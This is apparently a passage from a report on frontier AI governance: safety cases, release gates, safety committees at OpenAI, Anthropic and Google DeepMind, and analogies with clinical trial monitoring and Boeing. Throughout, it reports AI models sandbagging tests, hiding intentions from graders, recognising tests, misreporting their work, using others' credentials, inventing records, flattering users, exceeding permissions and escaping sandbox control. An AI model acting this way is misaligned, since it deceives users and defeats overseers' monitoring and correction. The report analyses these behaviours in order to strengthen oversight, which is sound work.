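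OpenAI acknowledges that the two reports parallel ones in Anthropic's policy at the time. Because the reports are separate, a team can't hide an alarming capability in a long description of its filters, and reviewers have to see how dangerous the model would be if the filters failed.

The framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It counts harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model has High capability if it could significantly increase the risk of such harm through existing routes, and Critical capability if it could open unprecedented ones.

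These levels determine which gates apply. A model with High biological capability needs safeguards against misuse before external deployment. A model with High cyber capability needs those safeguards too, and it also needs safeguards against its own misalignment before large-scale internal use, because it might be able to disable the sandbox or the monitoring. At the Critical level, OpenAI needs adequate safeguards during development, even if it never intends to release the model.

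Testers could also misjudge the level if a model performed badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's answer is to either test in a way that overcomes it or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's real ability. The second option will be hard to apply when a product team can point to a low score and the reviewers only suspect sandbagging.

### Safety cases for training runs

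The capability and safeguard reports are based on tests of an existing model. OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases, published on 28 September 2026, apply earlier, while reinforcement learning is still changing the model.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. Test results can show that nobody found a problem, but the developer still has to argue that this makes the model safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties that argument to deployment "in a given context", so a case for an agent in a sandbox does little to show that the same agent is safe with access to the company's email.

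OpenAI's guidelines start with manual checks of the training data and penalties for models that exploit flaws in their tasks, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under the guidelines, automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because training could otherwise teach the model to hide its intentions. Developers should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which such recognition blocks further progress.

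The rest covers what happens if training goes wrong. Developers would attack their own sandboxes with versions of the model in training, store records of its actions where nobody can alter them, and monitor the run live. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, for instance as training data for another model.

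Several senior people, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and each could veto the run. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. This is a good idea because it gives them a personal reason to want a strong case, though it could also encourage them to make a weak one look strong.

thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, called the guidelines a good list of aspirations but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He wanted vetoes for the board and ordinary technical staff too, so that one level of management wouldn't hold them all. He also wanted a model's attempt to break the rules to count as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That would be an important addition. A developer that counts only successful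 escapes learns about its model's intentions after its sandbox has failed.

The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment, and OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn them into rules.

### A small worked example

Suppose a developer wants its own engineers to try a coding agent for four weeks. The reviewers have decided that the expected number of serious unauthorised actions that nobody stops must be below 0.5. The team submits this case:

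| Claim | Evidence | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim: the agent is safe enough for the trial | The two supporting claims below | The agent may be most likely to misbehave where the monitor is weakest |
| Supporting claim: the agent attempts a serious unauthorised action in at most 1 task in 1,000 | It made no attempts in 3,000 test tasks | It may have recognised the tests |
| Supporting claim: the monitor stops about 95% of attempts | It stopped 190 of 200 attempts that staff planted | Real attempts may look different |

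If an event never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Three thousand clean tests are therefore consistent with a rate as high as about 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000.

The engineers expect to give the agent 20,000 tasks. At the highest rate consistent with the test results, it would make 20 attempts and the monitor would miss 5% of them, or one, so the case fails. If the team limits the trial to 5,000 tasks, the expected number of missed attempts falls to 0.25, and the reviewers can pass the case with that condition. The monitor's true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 8%, but even then the expected number for the limited trial would be about 0.4.

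The remaining doubts matter more than this arithmetic. If the agent misbehaved only in ways the monitor couldn't recognise, all five attempts in the shorter trial would get through. Reviewers might therefore remove the agent's access to customer data, which would limit the harm even if both supporting claims were wrong.

Test awareness can also distort the evidence in either direction. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about what they were supposed to do in a test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the scores were useful for comparing models but less reliable for estimating how often one would misbehave, which the calculation above requires. OpenAI also has auditor agents that repeatedly alter tasks to provoke misbehaviour. They have caught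 models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data. A team could use such agents to look for situations that its 3,000 tasks left out.

### Gates at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. Its tests have alert thresholds meant to warn before a model reaches one of these levels. An alert leads to a response plan. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, lists several internal councils that can approve the plan. If the model has reached a critical level, Google requires an adequate safety case before external release. This version also extended the reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

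Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly required the company, for models that could automate research, to make an affirmative case that it had found the most pressing risks from misaligned goals and reduced them to an acceptable level. Under the 2026 policy, the Risk Reports contain the main argument about risk, so the review a model must pass consists mostly of the Responsible Scaling Officer's approval and the extra analysis for a significantly more capable model.

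Google's procedure ties the safety case more closely to the release decision, since an inadequate case should stop the release. Anthropic's reports are broader and give outsiders more information, but Anthropic can release a model between reports, as it did with Claude Opus 5 in the summer of 2026. Outsiders can check whether Anthropic published a report on time much more easily than they can check whether a Google council was right to accept a safety case. Anthropic could combine the two approaches by finishing the relevant part of the next Risk Report before it releases a model.

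### The GPT-4o update and GPT-6.1 Astra

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flattering, although expert testers had been uneasy about it. Reviewers had no test for sycophancy, so they had to weigh the testers' unease against good scores and a favourable A/B test. According to the company's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI launched the update because users who tried it seemed to like it, a decision the company later called wrong.

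OpenAI had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. People often like being agreed with, so these ratings probably favoured flattery. The A/B test also measured users' approval, so the launch decision relied on evidence with the same weakness as the training, and only the testers were in a position to notice.

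OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework ten days before the update. Even a perfect Capabilities Report wouldn't have revealed the flattery, because the framework doesn't track it.

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is the testers' judgement and the A/B test looks good. Under the new process, someone must explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch. The company also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to announce even subtle updates.

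In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when this might be unsafe, according to the extracts that thezvi quotes. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports Jain saying that the model had become more persistent but "didn't quite meet the bar".

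This time OpenAI had tests for the relevant behaviour and could compare the model with its predecessor. The reviewers also treated bad behaviour as a reason to stop, as the company had promised after the GPT-4o update. OpenAI's later tests for GPT-6.2 check whether the model misleads users or exceeds its permissions.

The decision is still weaker evidence for the gate than it seems. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, so it already had a strong product on sale. It also planned to train the same base model further, so it didn't lose all its work. The announcement came a week after OpenAI had paused the training of other models, and the day before AI executives were due to meet the president in Washington. Few companies would have wanted to release a less honest model that week. A better test would be a model that OpenAI badly needed to sell and that failed at a time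 of little public attention. NPR's report includes neither the scores nor the pass mark, so readers can't tell how close the decision was.

### Where gates fail

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to an update only if the update has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't cover. Some such rule is necessary because developers update models too often to give each version a full review. OpenAI noted in 2025 that it could improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and it built automated tests to keep up. These tests find only the problems somebody has already thought to measure. A small update may get no other review, in which case nobody would be there to notice that the model seems slightly off.

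Small updates can also add up to a large change, even when none looks alarming compared with the version before. If each version is 5% more likely to break a rule than the last, the rate after ten updates is about 63% higher than at the start. Reviewers should therefore also compare every version with a fixed one, such as the last model that had a full review.

Internal use provides some of the best evidence about a model, but it also exposes the company to the model before that evidence exists. A required review before any internal use of OpenAI's long-running model would have had to rely on the same tests that, as Tarre reported, missed the model's failures. It therefore makes sense to widen access in steps, with a review before each one. Rules that apply only to "large-scale" internal use don't guarantee this, since a few researchers can give a model a great deal of access.

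Developers can also use a limited trial to get round a required review. Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times article *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024) that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without approval from the joint safety board. Microsoft at first denied this and then confirmed it. The board had authority over releases, but the people running the trial didn't ask for its approval.

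Some evidence arrives after the company has committed to a launch. The reviewers then have to justify a delay, when the product team should have to justify going ahead. OpenAI avoided part of this problem with GPT-6 Astra by giving no specific date when it announced on 1 September that a broad release was coming soon. But it released the model two days later and updated some of its alignment tests on 22 September, according to the change log in the model's system card (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI was right to add the new results, which came too late to affect the release decision but could have been a reason to restrict or withdraw the model. Shorter testing periods make such late evidence more likely.

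A company can also change the standard when a model gets close to it. SD Times' *OpenAI creates a framework for understanding and dealing with the risks* reported that under OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, the company could release only models with a risk score of "medium" or lower after safeguards, and could further develop only those at "high" or lower. The 2025 version replaced these fixed limits with a judgement about whether the safeguards were sufficient. The change is smaller than it looks, because the old scores already took safeguards into account.

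OpenAI also left the safeguards for Critical models unspecified in 2025, but promised to halt development of any such model until it had worked them out. On 7 August 2026 it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, because the model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that by 18 August OpenAI was looking to revise the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra was Critical. The company released the restricted version on 3 September.

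The new safeguards were substantive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the additional monitoring alone added about 20% in computing overhead. But OpenAI had already had sixteen months to decide what a Critical model would need, and it did much of that work while a valuable model was waiting. Even honest reviewers would find it hard to write a standard that the waiting model was certain to fail.

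The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These limits are reasonable, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

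OpenAI later proposed thresholds that the whole industry would share, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. It suggested basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and making the first one depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the model. A company would find it harder to change a threshold that its competitors had also agreed to. Until such thresholds exist, a developer that rewrites a standard while a model is under review could publish its verdict under both the old and new wording.

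## Standing safety committees and their powers

If a developer rewrites a safety standard while a model is under review, someone other than the managers who want to release the model should be able to object. This is one reason to have a standing committee, a permanent body with a written mandate to review safety. Several frontier developers have something similar, but some of these bodies can only advise, while others can halt a release.

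### What makes a committee strong or weak

A committee can act only within its mandate, and disputes tend to arise over borderline cases. If the mandate covers "releases", for example, someone may argue that a trial with a few thousand users isn't a release.

Committee members who run a product team, or whose bonuses depend on a launch, have to argue against their own interests to delay it. Outsiders don't have that conflict but may not understand the test results. A committee can include both, as long as the product staff can't outvote the rest.

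Committee members need the right to see raw results and to question staff in private, because if they hear only from managers, they will miss whatever the managers missed. Part-time members can make little use of that right without staff of their own. Five directors who each give two days a month have a total of ten working days a month, and the documents on a single model can run to hundreds of pages.

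A committee that meets every three months can't review a launch planned for next week unless someone can call an extra meeting. A committee's power to advise on, delay or stop a launch matters most in an open dispute, but without enough information, it will rarely know when it has reason to object.

### How OpenAI's committee began

OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, just after Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike left the company. They had led a team working on how to control AI much more capable than people, and OpenAI had disbanded the team. OpenAI (2024) named the board's chair, Bret Taylor, as head of the committee, with Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman as members.

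Altman's membership of the committee was a weakness. As chief executive, he made management's final decision on whether to release a model, and the committee would advise the board about such decisions. Fortune (2024) overstated his role when it reported that he would lead the committee.

The committee's first task was to review OpenAI's safety processes and make recommendations within 90 days. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies the robustness of AI models, joined in August.

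OpenAI published the results in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). It adopted recommendations in five areas: independent governance, security, transparency, work with outside organisations, and a single safety framework with clear criteria for launches. Several recommendations were vague. On transparency, for instance, OpenAI promised to look for more ways to explain its safety work but set no deadline.

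After the recommendation on governance, the committee immediately became an independent board committee, with Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Altman, the chief executive, and Taylor left. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases, and together with the full board, it could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. Removing the chief executive was an improvement, but the committee was independent only of management, since all four members still sat on the board that also oversaw the business.

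### The terms agreed with two attorneys general

A non-profit controlled OpenAI's business, and the company wanted a new structure that would make it easier to raise money. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in October 2025 in return for a list of commitments. The business became a public benefit corporation, which may pursue a public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it, and the safety committee became a committee of the Foundation's board.

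According to Not For Private Gain, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security issues, not shareholders' profits. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The committee has a contractual right to approve the company's actions in this area, and can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a release. The company must provide, free of charge, the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs.

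Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, may sit on the Foundation's board but not the company's. O'Brien (2025) reports in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* that he can still attend every meeting of the company's board and see the information it receives about safety decisions. Within a year, at least one other director also had to serve only on the Foundation's board.

Few safety committees have a power as strong as a contractual right to say no, backed by promises to two public authorities. Kolter told O'Brien, though, that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. Even so, OpenAI would now find it much harder to take those powers away.

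OpenAI has not published the contract or said which decisions count as "safety and security". Outsiders cannot tell, for instance, whether the company needed the committee's approval to restart its hacking tests four days before the attack on Hugging Face.

### Two requests for delay

Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever held up a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Six months later, in spring 2026, he had to answer in court, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and his fellow co-founder Altman. Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. On many other occasions, he said, members had asked for more information before their final review, and waiting for it had delayed the model. He said nobody had resisted.

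This is the best evidence that the committee uses its powers, though it doesn't show how hard the decisions were. Kolter's testimony, as quoted in Not For Private Gain, doesn't specify which models the committee delayed or what the company changed as a result. The absence of resistance is much more impressive if the delays made OpenAI miss an important launch than if they lasted three days.

The main criticism is that the committee lacks staff. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire people. By September 2026 he had co-written the Not For Private Gain report, which found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, although the Foundation had hired several people to give away money.

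Asked whether the Foundation had staff for safety research, Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". Taken literally, his answer leaves the safety committee with no role, but he may not have been thinking about oversight.

Critics also object that the OpenAI Foundation and the company have nearly identical boards. When Not For Private Gain published its report, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The two newest directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The agreements require directors who sit on both boards to train yearly on their separate duties. These directors must ignore profit when they decide about safety, but nobody can see whether they do.

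### Paul Christiano's appointment

OpenAI answered part of this criticism in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and later evaluated frontier models for the American government. He is a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he appears to be the second Foundation-only director that the agreements required by late October.

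The Foundation did not publish a full list of the committee's members with the announcement. If all four members from 2024 remain, the committee now has five, and the three who also sit on the company's board are still a majority.

Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that he finds the other members of the committee serious about these issues. This partly answers the critics, although he had only just joined.

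Christiano thinks the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. The committee itself is hard to judge by that standard, because its meetings are confidential, its contract is secret, and the public learned of its two formal requests only because of a lawsuit.

A second lawsuit raises the question of what the committee knew. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who had negotiated the state's agreement a year earlier, sued OpenAI and the Foundation over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and that it admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California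 AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

Not For Private Gain had already asked OpenAI to disclose how it kept the committee informed of such incidents. The answer would be more revealing than a count of delayed models, because a committee can only act on incidents it knows about.

Employees are another source of information, but some of them may now be reluctant to talk. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, addressed an open letter to the committee and two other oversight bodies. They wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI denies punishing them for raising concerns, while they say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. The committee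 could find out how frightened people are by interviewing the safety teams in confidence, but it would need staff to do so.

### The advisory group, management and the committee

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reports to management, and the board committee oversees management. The company's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms. Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether to accept the group's recommendations. The Preparedness Framework also lets management decide without the group, so its members can't block a release by withholding their advice. The committee can ask for reports and review management's decision, and the board can reverse it.

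The people who know the evidence best can only advise. The executive who decides has the most to gain from a launch, and the directors who can overrule him usually see the evidence last. This arrangement can work if the directors hear about disagreements quickly. For example, if the group asks for two more weeks of tests and Altman refuses, Kolter ought to receive the group's reasons the same day, without having to ask, because the model may be in public use a week later.

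The release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 shows why the committee shouldn't simply accept the Safety Advisory Group's view. The Midas Project, a watchdog, claimed that OpenAI had broken Californian law by releasing the model without the safeguards its framework required for a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. According to Fortune (2026), it said that tests and expert judgement, including the group's, had confirmed that the model couldn't. But the company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this kind of autonomy.

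The case therefore depended on an ambiguous rule and an indirect test, and the interpretation OpenAI chose also let it ship the product. An internal group that reports to management is badly placed to settle such a question alone.

The group's position is less secure than it was. The Preparedness Framework makes it responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. Not For Private Gain points out that this duty is missing from the Frontier Governance Framework, the document that California can penalise OpenAI for breaking.

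The group also depends on others for its evidence. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the technical work has moved to several teams, someone still has to combine their findings for the group.

### Anthropic's officer and trust

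Anthropic gives much of the same work to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also the company's chief science officer, took the job in October 2024. Someone that senior can see any test result he asks for and is hard to ignore. But he also shares responsibility for building the models he has to judge, and colleagues who see a problem he has missed can't outvote him.

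The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, by contrast, work outside the company and have no financial stake in it. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that Christopher Stubbs, a physicist, joined the trust in October 2026. Other trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Christiano was one of the first five trustees in 2023, so he has now served on oversight bodies at both companies.

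The trust advises Anthropic's leaders on major decisions and can appoint a majority of the board. Apart from its role in approving certain Risk Reports, its power lies mainly in choosing directors. If the trustees thought a release planned for next month was reckless, they could warn the chief executive or press the directors to step in. Replacing the directors would take time, and the new ones would have to learn the job. The trust is therefore better suited to addressing a slow decline in the company's standards than a dispute about one launch.

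Anthropic disclosed in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could also change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted a way to correct mistakes. That's a fair reason, but the investors who could use this provision are also the people most likely to lose money if the trustees get their way.

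### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind relies on internal councils, and *Taking a Responsible Path to AGI* (2025) names two. The Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by the company's chief operating officer, checks projects against Google's AI principles. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from very capable systems. These two and a third, which covers compliance across Google, are the councils that can approve a response plan after an alert. Their leaders understand the technology and have real authority, but they all work for Google.

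Google tried an outside council in 2019. It announced the members in late March and closed the council in early April, after employees objected to one of them.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025) leaves senior managers to decide whether to request more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. The company's Oversight Board rules on Facebook and Instagram posts and has no say over AI releases. xAI's Risk Management Framework (2025) makes individual employees responsible for particular risks. As of early December 2026, neither company appears to have publicly named a board committee devoted to model safety.

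That may soon change, because both companies signed the White House accord. Under the accord, the board committee is meant to be independent and to receive reports from internal and external reviewers, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the signatories, with SpaceX representing its subsidiary xAI, agreed in December to aim for a first committee meeting on the accord by 31 January 2027. Holding one meeting is a modest goal. An independent committee will be hard to achieve at Meta, because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who displease him.

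### How Microsoft got round a joint safety board

OpenAI and Microsoft's joint Deployment Safety Board formally had a veto, which advisory groups lack. But in late 2022, Microsoft trialled an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval.

Keach Hagey's *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (2025), in the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's independent directors learned of the trial when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting where nobody had mentioned it. Hagey also reports that Altman once told the directors that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one.

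A later dispute was over whether GPT-4 Turbo needed the safety board's review. According to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers had said it didn't. The company's top lawyer told her he had not said that.

In each case, the lack of a reliable way to detect when someone had bypassed the board was a bigger problem than the board's formal power. A technical lock would have helped. If the servers can't run a new model for customers until the board's secretary enters an approval, a product team can't skip the review by accident, and skipping it on purpose leaves a record.

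### Data monitoring committees in clinical trials

Data monitoring committees in medicine work on almost the opposite principle. In a large drug trial, patients and their doctors usually don't know who is getting the drug, but a committee of outside doctors and statisticians looks at the results while the trial is running. The committee meets at points set in advance and recommends whether to continue.

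In 1989 such a committee recommended stopping part of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which tested drugs that doctors already gave to many heart patients. Most doctors had expected the drugs to save lives. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reported that 63 of the 755 patients given encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 given a placebo.

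Committees need a stopping rule because repeated checks make false alarms more likely. Statisticians often treat a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time, which corresponds to a *z* score (the difference between the groups divided by its standard error) of 1.96. But if a committee checks the data four times and stops whenever *z* passes 1.96, a useless drug has about a 13% chance of seeming to make a difference.

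Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a popular solution in 1979. With *K* equally spaced checks, the trial stops at check *k* if *z* reaches *C* × √(*K*/*k*), where *C* is chosen to keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%. For four checks, *C* is about 2.024.

| Check | Share of the data collected | *z* needed to stop | Equivalent significance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 4.05 | 0.005% |
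| 2 | 50% | 2.86 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 75% | 2.34 | 1.9% |
| 4 | 100% | 2.02 | 4.3% |

Suppose a trial will enrol 1,000 patients in each group. Halfway through, 60 of 500 have died on the placebo and 40 of 500 on the drug. The *z* score is 2.11, which would be significant in a single test but is well below the 2.86 needed to stop at this check, so the trial continues. If the death rates stay the same, *z* reaches 2.58 at the third check and the trial stops early because the drug works.

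Before a long training run, an AI developer could schedule a review after each quarter of the planned computing and write down how many escape attempts by the model would stop the run. Managers would then have to agree to the limit before they knew whether the run would reach it.

Copying the O'Brien-Fleming boundary itself would be a mistake. It makes early stopping difficult because a few good results shouldn't be enough to declare that a drug works. Early signs of trouble with a possibly dangerous model deserve more weight, which is also why trials often make it easier to stop for harm than for benefit. A trial also has a comparison group and one main outcome, such as death, while a model can misbehave in ways that nobody thought to measure. A fixed limit should therefore be one of several reasons to stop.

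### Boeing's missing committee

After two Boeing 737 Max crashes killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019, shareholders sued the company's directors for failing to oversee safety. A Delaware court allowed the main claim to proceed in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). Such claims are very hard to bring under Delaware law because shareholders generally have to show that directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring a central risk, or that they knowingly ignored the system's warnings.

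The court found that the shareholders had adequately alleged both. They alleged that Boeing's board had no committee with direct responsibility for aircraft safety, didn't discuss the subject regularly and had no procedure that required managers to report on it. The court had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true, and the parties settled before trial for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

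Boeing had already created an Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019. It also set up a safety organisation whose head reported to both the committee and the chief engineer, so directors didn't depend entirely on the business units for information. Creating the committee fixed the legal problem much faster than the one in the factory. In January 2024, more than four years after the committee was created, a panel blew out of a 737 Max in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. The next month, an expert panel for the US aviation regulator reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and other employees on safety culture.

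OpenAI's directors are in a better position than Boeing's were on the first part of the legal test, because they have a safety committee. Their position on the second part, which concerns ignored warnings, depends on which warnings reached them.

| Body and mandate | Members | Independence from product staff | Information and own staff | When it acts | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group: severe risks | Company leaders | Low, since management appoints them | Evidence from technical teams | When a decision goes to it | Advises |
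| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee: safety and security across OpenAI | Foundation directors, with Kolter as chair | Outside management, but most seem to be company directors too | Briefings and reports; no known staff | Before major releases; full schedule not public | Delays or stops |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer: the company's safety policy | One senior employee | Low | Broad internal access | Continuously | Withholds approval |
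| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: the company's public purpose | Outsiders | High | Risk Reports and internal criticism of them | Schedule not public | Appoints directors; approves some reports |
| Google DeepMind's councils: principles, extreme risks, compliance | Senior employees | Low | Internal evidence | When a model sets off an alert, among other occasions | Approve response plans |
| Deployment Safety Board: releases above a set capability | OpenAI and Microsoft | Low, since both sold the models | Had no reliable way to detect a skipped review | Before release | Veto, which Microsoft bypassed |
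| Data monitoring committee: one clinical trial | Outside doctors and statisticians | High | Results hidden from the trial's staff; a statistician | At points fixed in advance | Usually advises |
| Boeing's Aerospace Safety Committee: aircraft safety | Directors | Outside management | A safety chief who reports to it | At board committee meetings | Oversees management |

### Veto or advice

*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), by Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, divides board design into five choices: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether these bind the company, and its resources. The paper sets out options for each choice and does not recommend one design for every company. The five choices are a useful reminder that a veto is not enough, because a company can grant one but give the board too few resources to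 use it well.

The case for giving a safety committee a veto is that managers can ignore its advice when a launch is valuable enough. In 2022, the AI ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, voted 8 to 4 against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. After a school shooting in Texas, the chief executive announced plans for such drones anyway. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The advisers got the result they wanted only by resigning publicly, which they could do just once.

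Giving a safety committee a veto has its own problems. Members may depend on managers for the facts they would need to overrule those managers. Using the veto means confronting management, so members may keep saving it for a more serious case and never use it. Engineers may check their own work less carefully if they think the committee will catch their mistakes. The committee can also be wrong, and blocking a new model may leave the public using an older one with weaker safeguards.

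Data monitoring committees in clinical trials can be effective with only the power to advise. The trial's sponsor usually makes the final decision, but the committee has seen results that the sponsor hasn't, and both agreed on the stopping rule beforehand. Ignoring the advice would also be hard to explain to the regulator that must later approve the drug. AI developers mostly face no such regulator, so an advisory committee at an AI company needs more formal power to have the same influence.

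The best compromise is probably a power to delay that is easy to use. The committee could hold a release for up to 30 days to gather more evidence, without having to prove that the model is dangerous. A longer stop would need written reasons and a vote of the full board. If management rejected the internal advisory group's recommendation, the release would wait until the committee had read the group's reasons. Because an unnecessary hold would set the company back by only a few weeks, cautious directors might be willing to impose one. Kolter's testimony suggests that OpenAI's committee already works partly this way, since it has delayed models far more often by asking for data than by making a formal request.

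## Pauses in normal operations

A safety committee can hold back one model while the rest of the company carries on as usual. Sometimes the company has to pause normal work too, because that work may be the source of the danger or because the people who could find a fault are too busy to look. A date, an accident, a numerical threshold or one person's judgement may trigger the pause.

Every pause also needs resumption criteria, the conditions that work must meet before it restarts. Without them, managers tend to restart work when they run out of patience.

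| Kind of pause | Trigger | Scope | Usual length | Activity during the pause | Resumption criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned stand-down | A date set in advance | A unit or a whole organisation | Hours to days | Training, discussion, a search for hidden faults | Staff have completed the programme |
| Halt after an incident | Harm or a near miss | Whatever might share the cause | Days to months | Investigation and repair | Someone in charge accepts the repairs |
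| Freeze at a measured limit | A figure crosses an agreed line | The activity behind the figure | Until the figure recovers or new safeguards are ready | Work on the cause, plus urgent fixes | The figure or the safeguards meet the agreed standard |
| Individual's stop-work decision | A worker's judgement | One task | Minutes to a day | Getting help, tools or information | The worker or a supervisor is satisfied |

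### Military stand-downs

In the American armed forces, a stand-down usually follows an accident. In April 2023 the Army's chief of staff grounded all its pilots, except those on critical missions, after two helicopter collisions had killed twelve soldiers in a month. Pilots could fly again once they had done extra training, and active-duty units had a week in early May to do it. The condition was clear, but meeting it showed only that pilots had attended the training. According to the Army Combat Readiness Center, in the fiscal year that began that October the Army had 15 flight accidents of the most serious class, its worst rate in more than a decade.

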